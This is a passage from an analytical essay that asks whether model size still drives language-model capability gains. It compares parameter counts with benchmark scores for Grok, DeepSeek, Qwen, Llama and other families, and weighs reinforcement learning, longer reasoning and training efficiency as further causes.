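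| Grok 4.7 | Released September 2026 | 2.1 trillion | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| Grok 4.8 | In testing | 2.5 trillion | 1.2 | 1.09 |
| Grok 5 | Not released | 6 trillion | 2.4 | 1.55 |

A second report supports the 0.5 trillion figure for Grok 4.20 that MindStudio attributed to Musk. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) describes a 0.5-trillion-parameter network called "v8-small" that was handling Grok's regular traffic on the social platform X in June, and a newer 1.5-trillion-parameter network behind Grok 4.5.

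Under the rule, Grok 4.20 should have been 41% as capable as Grok 4 unless xAI had made its data six times as good. Epoch AI scores Grok 4.20 higher than Grok 4, at 154.3 versus 147.1.

That 7-point gain is uncertain, because Grok 4.20's interval runs from 148.8 to 161.3. Grok 4.3 Beta came out two months later and scored only 148.9. It may have used the same small network, since v8-small was still in service in June, so the true score of a half-trillion-parameter Grok could be nearer 149 than 154. That would still be above Grok 4's score. Even a fall from the top of Grok 4's interval to the bottom of Grok 4.20's would be only 4.9 points, less than the 6.5 the rule requires.

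Grok 4 scored 8 points higher than Grok 3, although Musk said that both use a 3-trillion-parameter model. Epoch AI estimates that training compute rose by about 40%, but it labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative.

#### Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7

The next two steps are useful to compare because one kept the size the same and the other increased it. IT之家's *马斯克预告Grok 4.7* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, gives Musk's figures as 1.5 trillion parameters for Grok 4.6 and 2.1 trillion for Grok 4.7, an increase of 40%. The developer, now called SpaceXAI, has published neither number, but its *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) confirms that the model has "a new, larger base model compared to Grok 4.6".

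Grok 4.6 had the same claimed size as Grok 4.5. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the changes were a longer period of supplemental training, curated data that other models had written, a better optimiser and a new round of fine-tuning on examples from Grok 4.5.

Free Press Journal's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6 With Focus On Agentic AI* lists SpaceXAI's own scores on DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering benchmark. Grok 4.5 scored 54% and Grok 4.6 scored 65.9%, a gain of about 12 points with no increase in size. In September SpaceXAI reported 65.2% for Grok 4.6 and 71.0% for Grok 4.7, a gain of about 6 points with 40% more parameters. The higher starting point doesn't explain the smaller gain, which is still only about half as large as the first on the S-shaped curve that the Epoch index uses for scores.

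Even those 6 points can't be attributed to the extra parameters alone, because SpaceXAI also gave Grok 4.7 a longer reinforcement learning run on harder tasks, many of which take hours to complete. The company reported larger gains on some other tests, such as a rise from 20.3% to 38.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets long tasks in a computer's command line. But most of those comparisons ran Grok 4.7 at a higher effort setting than Grok 4.6. TecnoAndroid's *Grok 4.7 debutta* (2026), from an Italian technology site, reports that Grok 4.7 used about 81,000 output tokens per task at its setting and Grok 4.6 about 36,000. The DeepSWE comparison avoids this problem because both models ran at high effort.

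Scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, are not directly comparable. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the version used in August, up from 56 for Grok 4.5. On the version used in September, Grok 4.6 scored 44 and Grok 4.7, a larger model, scored 46. A forecaster who compared Grok 4.6's August score with Grok 4.7's September score would wrongly conclude that the larger model was 15 points worse.

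Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would surpass every existing model, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. After its release, TecnoAndroid listed six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta ahead of it on the Artificial Analysis index.

The release was also several days late, for a reason unrelated to size. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) says the probable cause was a reinforcement learning setting that penalised long answers too heavily, so the model gave up on difficult tasks too early and didn't check its work carefully. One badly chosen setting could evidently undo much of the benefit of a larger network.

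#### Grok 4.8 and Grok 5

The same report from IT之家 says Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion parameters and quotes Musk as saying that its initial training would finish that week, in mid-September. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that on 10 November he rated it below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and called it "not yet incredible". Pretraining was complete, but reinforcement learning was still going on. On 29 November, *xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Big Hat Group, described Grok 4.8 as reportedly still in beta testing, with no public benchmark result, price or release date.

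Grok 5 had not come out either. In November 2026, Musk predicted that it "should exceed Opus 5.5" within two or three months. A year earlier, he had expected to release it in the first quarter of 2026.

The rule's forecasts for Grok 5 are inconsistent with Grok 4.20's score. With a data-quality multiplier of 1, the rule predicts that Grok 5 will be 1.4 times as capable as Grok 4 and 3.5 times as capable as Grok 4.20. Together, these forecasts imply that Grok 4 is more capable than Grok 4.20, but Grok 4.20 scored higher.

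### Open-weight models that grew

Musk might be wrong about Grok's sizes, so it is necessary to also check open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can count. DeepSeek and Alibaba both released open-weight models and then larger successors.

DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 with 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion of them active, and scored 133.0. A year later DeepSeek-V3.2, with the same number of parameters, scored 146.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed in April 2026 with 2.4 times the total parameters and 1.3 times the active ones, and scored 149.7.

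The rule with a multiplier of 1 predicts a gain of 3.1 points from V3.2 to V4-Pro, which matches the measured gain. But the match depends on the starting model. V3 is the same size as V3.2, so the rule also predicts a gain of 3.1 points from V3 to V4-Pro, and the measured gain was 16.7. Most of that improvement came before DeepSeek made the model larger.

Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro also used more than twice as much training compute as V3.2 (9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP versus 4.2 × 10²⁴). Active parameters rose by only a third, so most of the increase came from training on more tokens.

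Alibaba's Qwen models show a similar pattern. Between the July 2025 version of Qwen3 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, total parameters rose by about 70%, from 235 billion to 397 billion, while active parameters fell by about a quarter, from 22 billion to 17 billion. The index score rose by 2.0 points. The rule gives a rise of 1.9 points when applied to total parameters and a fall of 0.9 when applied to active ones. The April version of Qwen3, which is the same size as the July version, scored 5.3 points lower, so three months of further work at the same size raised the score more than twice as much as the move to the larger model.

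These matches are weaker evidence than they seem. The 90% interval for each model is about 9 or 10 points wide, so a forecast gain of 2 or 3 points could match the measurement by chance. Always predicting a gain of 3 points, regardless of size, would have worked about as well on these two steps.

For Meta's models, the predicted change in score depends heavily on whether total or active parameters are counted. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for each token. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. The total count hardly changed, but the active count fell to about one twenty-fourth, for which the rule would predict a fall of 11 points. Maverick scored 4 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B, with about one seventeenth of the training compute.

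The link between size and capability is even weaker across developers. DeepSeek-V3.2, released five months after Grok 4, scored within half a point of it with less than a quarter of its claimed size. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 also used less than 1% of Grok 4's training compute.

### Larger and smaller models from the same release

The best evidence that size helps comes from models that one developer builds at about the same time. They usually share much of their training data, code and post-training methods, so fewer other differences can explain the gap in their scores. The table again uses total parameters.

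| Smaller and larger model | Size ratio | ECI of each | Gain | Gain per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 8.8 | 116.1 and 122.5 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 8.8 | 115.1 and 125.4 | 10.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 405B | 5.8 | 125.4 and 129.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B and 27B | 3.0 | 119.4 and 122.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 3.7 | 130.5 and 133.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
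| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Plus | 11.3 | 144.1 and 147.0 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

The larger model scored higher in every pair. If each doubling of capability adds 5 points, the square-root rule gives 2.5 points for each doubling of size. Across the Llama 3.1 family, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, the average gain per doubling of size was also 2.5 points, so the rule is at least plausible when the method stays the same.

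However, 2.5 points per doubling is too high for most pairs. If capability grows as size raised to some power p, then p is the gain per doubling divided by 5. In the table, p ranges from 0.16 to 0.66, and only one pair exceeds the rule's 0.5. The gain per doubling also falls within the Llama 3.1 family, from 3.3 points between the two smaller models to 1.4 between the two larger ones. Meta trained all three on roughly 15 trillion tokens, and the Chinchilla formula predicts such diminishing returns when a developer enlarges a network without adding data.

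The individual figures are rough. Llama 3.1 8B's score has an interval of 105.5 to 121.3, so its gap to the 70-billion-parameter model could be much smaller or larger than 10 points. It even scored slightly below the earlier Llama 3 8B.

Comparing Llama 4 Scout with Maverick isolates total parameters better than comparing the other pairs, because both models use 17 billion parameters per token but have different numbers of experts. Epoch AI estimates 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Scout and 2.2 × 10²⁴ for Maverick, which implies that Maverick trained on about half as many tokens. Maverick still scored 2.5 points higher. The intervals overlap, but the result fits the earlier finding that extra experts lower the loss even when the computation per token doesn't change.

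Developers of closed models don't publish sizes, but they do say which model in a family is larger. In these families too, larger models scored higher. Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest, scored 117.3, 119.7 and 126.9. GPT-5 nano, mini and the full GPT-5 scored 140.9, 145.8 and 150.0.

A larger model's advantage can disappear within a single generation. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, scored 146.5, slightly above the mid-sized GPT-5 mini from seven months earlier. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3.5 model, came out within eight months of Claude 3 Opus and scored slightly higher, at 127.5. GPT-5 nano also scored 3 points higher than GPT-4.5, the largest model in the GPT series.

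A larger model may not score higher than a smaller one if the developer trains them differently. Qwen3-Max has about a trillion parameters, four times as many as Qwen3 235B, and was trained with about three times as much compute. But Epoch AI scored it at 144.2, slightly below the 145.0 of the smaller model's July version. Alibaba had trained the July version to reason at length before answering, while the version of Qwen3-Max that Epoch AI scored answers directly.

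Distillation could make these comparisons understate the value of size. If a developer uses its largest model to train the smaller ones, the smaller models improve because of the large one, and the gap between them narrows. But developers may also put more effort into post-training their flagship, which would overstate the value of size.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, is the main recent evidence that size still matters. Many observers believe it is far larger than Anthropic's Opus models. It was substantially more capable than earlier models, and some of these observers took this as proof that a big increase in parameters still improves performance. In their view, models improved at constant size for a while because developers were taking up cheaper methods they had neglected, and a developer that combined those methods with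 a much larger network would pull ahead of its competitors.

The argument is plausible. Every family in the table above improved with size, and nothing in the record suggests the effect has disappeared. Developers also still spend money on larger models. TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek is training a model with 2 trillion parameters and plans one with 8 trillion, although its recent V4.1 Flash has only 552 billion.

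Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, replied that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend on the Epoch index. If so, a forecaster who extended the trend without knowing the model's size would have predicted its score about as well as one who knew it. That is a strong argument against claims of a sudden jump, but it doesn't show that the extra parameters were useless, because growth in size may be part of what keeps new models on the trend.

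The score of Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, is weak evidence about the effect of size without a known parameter count. Epoch AI scores it at 161.0, compared with 158.3 for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days earlier. Anthropic's flagship models gained about 15 points in the preceding year, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.8, so a 2.7-point lead equals roughly two months of progress at that rate. About 70% of each model's 90% interval overlaps with the other's.

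If size alone produced the 2.7-point difference, Fable 5 could be 1.8 to 10 times as large as Opus 4.8, based on the rates in the table of model families. It could also be the same size but better trained. These explanations fit the score equally well, and Anthropic has not published a parameter count for either model.

Anthropic's later releases don't resolve the question. According to International Business Times UK, the company said in September that Claude Opus 5.5 performed comparably to Claude Fable 5.1 on most workloads. In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and recommended them for particularly demanding work, while still recommending Opus 5.5 for most everyday tasks. If the Fable and Mythos models are larger than Opus, this could mean that size matters most on the hardest problems. To test that, outsiders would need the total and active parameter counts of both lines,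 and enough detail to tell whether they were trained the same way.

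## What produced the gains that size does not explain?

Much of the improvement at constant size since late 2024 came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and from having models write out long reasoning before they answer. More efficient pretraining also contributed, but estimates of how fast pretraining efficiency improves differ by a factor of 20. Developers made these changes together and each affects the others, so nobody can divide the gain among them exactly.

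### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In pretraining, a model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes successful answers more likely. People take a long time to judge answers, but a computer can quickly check a sum or run a program, so a developer can repeat the process millions of times.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model. Each training step went as follows:

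1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, reasoning before it gave a final answer.
2. A program checked the answers, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did following the required format.
3. The procedure compared each answer with the other 15 to the same question: advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.
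4. It adjusted the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far the model could change.

Leaving aside the format reward, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

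R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, with no added parameters. DeepSeek started from a pretrained network and used no worked examples from people, so the rise came from reinforcement learning and the longer answers it encouraged.

### DeepSeek at 671 billion parameters

DeepSeek's V3, R1 and V3.2 are the same size, and V3 and R1 share the same pretrained base. The V3.2 figures come from DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), and some of its test set-ups differ from the earlier ones.

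| Benchmark | V3 (December 2024) | R1 (January 2025) | V3.2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | Not listed |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | 82.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,386 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 49.2 | 73.1 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.1 | Not listed |

From V3 to R1, scores improved most in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answers. The score on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, rose by only 5 points.

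On SWE-bench Verified, the gains closely followed the training tasks. R1 scored only 7 points higher than V3, and Guo and colleagues explain that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take so long to run. DeepSeek then trained V3.2 on more than 24,000 coding tasks from real software projects, and the score rose by another 24 points. Part of that rise may come from different software around the model.

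The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that V3's post-training already included reasoning distilled from early R1 models, so the gap between V3 and R1 probably understates the effect of reinforcement learning.

These gains took little compute at first. V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours to train, and post-training accounted for 5,000 of them, or 0.2%. R1 needed another 147,000 hours, which DeepSeek valued at $294,000. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts that at about 5% of the total compute. By V3.2, reinforcement learning used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining.

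V3.2 also had more pretraining. DeepSeek took V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1, changed it to use less computation when comparing tokens in long texts, and trained it on another 944 billion tokens. To test whether this mattered, the company gave the new network the same post-training as V3.1-Terminus. The resulting model, V3.2-Exp, performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus, so the later gain from V3.2-Exp to V3.2 probably came from post-training. The test doesn't cover the earlier step from R1 to V3.1.

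Following one model through a single training run avoids most of these complications. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports results for two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi whose parameter counts stayed fixed during reinforcement learning. MiMo-V2.6-Pro rose from 58.4% to 72.6% on DeepSWE during a run that cost $2.6 million, and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash rose from 48.7% to 65.7% during one that cost $0.9 million.

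### Thinking longer before answering

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, however hard the question is, so if it answers immediately, it must find the solution within that fixed amount. Writing out intermediate steps first lets it build on earlier tokens, check a result, find a mistake and start again.

A model can use more compute on a question by writing a longer answer, without being made larger. Writing ten times as many tokens takes about as much computation as having a model with ten times the active parameters write an answer of the original length.

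Guo and colleagues tested R1 on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 solved 61.8% of them and used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, ranging from fewer than 7,000 on simple problems to more than 18,000 on the hardest. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without a long reasoning stage, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens.

Extra tokens don't help much unless the model can use them. GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME 2024, and taking its most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised that only to 13.4%, since separate attempts can't build on one another. R1-Zero learned to use long answers during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in its answers.

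DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale is the same size as the standard V3.2, but DeepSeek trained it with a weaker penalty for long answers. On GPQA Diamond, Speciale scored 85.7% with about 16,000 tokens per answer, compared with 82.4% and 7,000 tokens for the standard model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, it scored 30.6% with 35,000 tokens, compared with 25.1% and 21,000. Longer answers may not explain the whole difference, because DeepSeek also trained Speciale only on reasoning data.

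### How much is reinforcement learning worth?

In October 2025, Toby Ord, an Oxford University philosopher who has written essays on AI scaling, tried to separate the effects of thinking time and reinforcement learning. He started with two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Over a roughly hundredfold increase in compute, more thinking time raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

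The second slope is about half the first, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain:

equivalent increase in thinking = √(increase in reinforcement learning)

Ten times as much reinforcement learning therefore improves performance about as much as letting the model use three times as many reasoning tokens, and 10,000 times as much has the same effect as 100 times as many tokens. Ord found the same pattern in OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. The older model needed roughly three times as many tokens to match o3.

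Despite these poor returns, scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile while it was a tiny part of training. If it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. Once it takes as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord concluded that the gains available for little extra compute were nearly over and that future progress would depend more on longer thinking, which a developer has to pay for with every answer.

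Readers raised several objections:

- The evidence is thin. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of its o1 charts, and so did xAI on a chart that Ord used to argue that reinforcement learning had caught up with pretraining in Grok 4.
- The estimate describes the methods of 2024 and 2025. Some research suggests that simple methods reach a ceiling while better ones keep improving predictably. The counterargument was that a forecaster can't count on a better method before someone finds it.
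- Reinforcement learning may teach new skills as well as longer reasoning. Ord accepts that it improves answers of a fixed length, but considers that effect smaller.
- Pretraining may not have stalled, as Ord believes. One reader estimated that GPT-4.5 used only about 15 times GPT-4's compute, whereas earlier GPT generations had each brought about a hundredfold increase. A smaller gain was therefore to be expected.

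The first objection is the most serious one against the exact ratio. A factor of three is a reasonable rule of thumb for OpenAI's early reasoning models on mathematics, but there is little reason to expect the same factor for another developer's models or for coding. The MiMo runs don't settle whether it holds there, because their scores kept rising with spending but the published results don't separate better reasoning from longer answers.

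### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

GPT-5 scores about 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used more compute than the one before.

Until about September 2024, developers used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training on most language models. New reasoning methods then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

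In an example with illustrative figures, Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would match that model's performance, which lowers the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI warns that the saving varies by benchmark and that its estimate rests on limited data.

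OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training takes longer on a larger model, each experiment is more expensive, and people have to design and collect high-quality tasks for it. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

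The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. If OpenAI used a larger model to write some of GPT-5's training data, it is unclear how much of that model's compute to count.

Epoch AI didn't expect the shift to last. It cited an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Tripling post-training after that would double total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI ran short of good data or training tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026,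 but its high scores can't confirm the prediction because they don't measure training compute.

Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how much scaling up post-training helps. Epoch AI says that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Ord estimates that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth about a hundredfold increase in pretraining, so tripling reinforcement learning would be worth only about a 1.4-fold increase in pretraining. They may differ partly because Epoch AI describes the first gains from a new method, while Ord describes a trend over several tenfold increases. They agree that post-training can be scaled up without adding much to the total budget only until it makes up a large share of that budget.

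### How fast does training become more efficient?

Researchers use effective compute to measure the gains from better methods and more hardware on one scale. If a new method reaches a given level of performance with a third of the compute, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with that method counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old one. A method's gain can come from network design, the optimiser or the data, including the filtering described earlier.

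Ho and others at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that efficiency improves about threefold each year. In December 2025, Epoch AI raised its estimate to about sixfold, with a range of 1 to 50. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, which is called "catch-up" progress.

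The last column of the table converts these rates into equivalent increases in parameter count. When compute is split optimally between model size and training data, a dense model's parameter count grows as the square root of compute. A threefold gain in efficiency therefore helps about as much as making the network 1.7 times as large and training it on 1.7 times as many tokens.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Equivalent growth in both parameters and tokens |
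|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6 (range 1 to 50) | 2.4 (1 to 7.1) |
| MIRI researcher, catch-up progress | 16 to 60 | 4.0 to 7.7 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it leaves out most of the benefit of post-training. The later estimates use benchmark scores, which include that benefit. Benchmark scores also rise when a developer trains on material that resembles the tests.

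Catch-up progress is faster because copying a result is easier than achieving it first. The later developer knows what is possible, can read about some of the methods and may train on the earlier model's answers. The rate also depends on how wasteful the first model was. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched Grok 4 five months later with less than 1% of Grok 4's estimated training compute, but this doesn't mean that all training became 100 times as efficient in that time.

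The catch-up rate doesn't apply to the next frontier model, because no stronger model exists for it to learn from. Epoch AI's range is more relevant, but it is so wide that a year of better methods could improve a model as much as a sevenfold increase in both parameters and data, or not at all.

### The densing law

The densing law makes a similar claim about parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence summarise the 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues that proposed it. The paper defines a model's capability density as:

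density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its benchmark score, divided by the number it actually has. A 7-billion-parameter model that performs like a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Across 29 open base models, Xiao and colleagues found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which means it grew roughly twelvefold each year. At that rate, a model with fewer than 6 billion parameters could match today's 70-billion-parameter model within a year.

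The law did not hold for factual recall on Li's test of obscure facts. If density had risen at the law's rate, scores among models of the same size should have increased by about 1.2 percentage points a month, but they hardly changed.

Li claimed to have falsified the densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence think that claim goes too far, although they consider the original paper "very suspect" for other reasons. Xiao and colleagues, who proposed the law, did not intend it to cover recall of rare facts, and models of a given size have improved greatly on tests such as MMLU and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The evidence supports rising density for skills but not for stored knowledge.

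A rise in density also doesn't have to mean that training has become more efficient, because a developer can improve a small model by training it for longer. In the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The smaller model is 3.5 times as dense without any improvement in data quality or network design, but training it takes about three times as much compute.

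### Why is it so hard to divide the credit?

Even a perfect record of what a developer changed wouldn't always show how much each change contributed. Suppose a developer enlarges its model and also adds reinforcement learning. These scores are invented:

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20 | 30 |
| Large model | 30 | 60 |

The total gain is 40 points. If we count the larger size first, it contributes 10 points and reinforcement learning contributes 30. If we count reinforcement learning first, it contributes 10 and size contributes 30. Both splits are valid because 20 of the 40 points appear only when the developer makes both changes. Outsiders usually see only the first and last of the four scores, so they can't calculate either split.

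Several experiments suggest that such interactions exist. Guo and colleagues report that reinforcement learning consistently failed to improve AIME results for a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a sparse one with 16 billion, but worked for models with 32, 230 and 671 billion. The smaller models wrote longer answers but tended to repeat themselves. In *Technical Report* (2025), a study of models trained to write the programming language Q, reinforcement learning usually lowered the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and helped larger ones. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds that larger models learn more from the same compute and the same number of examples, although the advantage levels off as models grow.

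Other results point to data instead. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters after the same pretraining on 50 billion tokens. The larger model started with better scores, but reinforcement learning improved it only slightly more than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain from reinforcement learning. Although DeepSeek failed with another model of 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning brought its 7-billion-parameter network specialised in mathematics to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version.

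The two sets of results are consistent if the important factor is how often the model succeeds before reinforcement learning begins. With 16 attempts per question, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance of producing at least one right answer to learn from. The chance rises to 15% at a success rate of 1% and 81% at 10%. A larger network can raise the initial success rate, but so can more relevant data.

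*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence for this explanation. In one experiment on mathematical reasoning, which kept model size at 7 billion parameters, the model showed the desired behaviour 26.6% of the time after fine-tuning on suitable examples, compared with 3.9% without this fine-tuning. Both versions learned the behaviour reliably when feedback was more frequent, but only the fine-tuned version did so with sparse rewards, which give the model little feedback.

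Distillation makes it even harder to tell how much each factor contributed to the gains. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter network by reinforcement learning alone and fine-tuned another of the same size on answers generated mostly by R1-series models. The first scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and the second scored 72.6%.

Developers can make progress without adding parameters to the models they release, but larger models can still score higher after the same fine-tuning. When DeepSeek fine-tuned four Qwen networks on the same 800,000 examples, their AIME 2024 scores were 28.9% at 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion, 69.7% at 14 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion.
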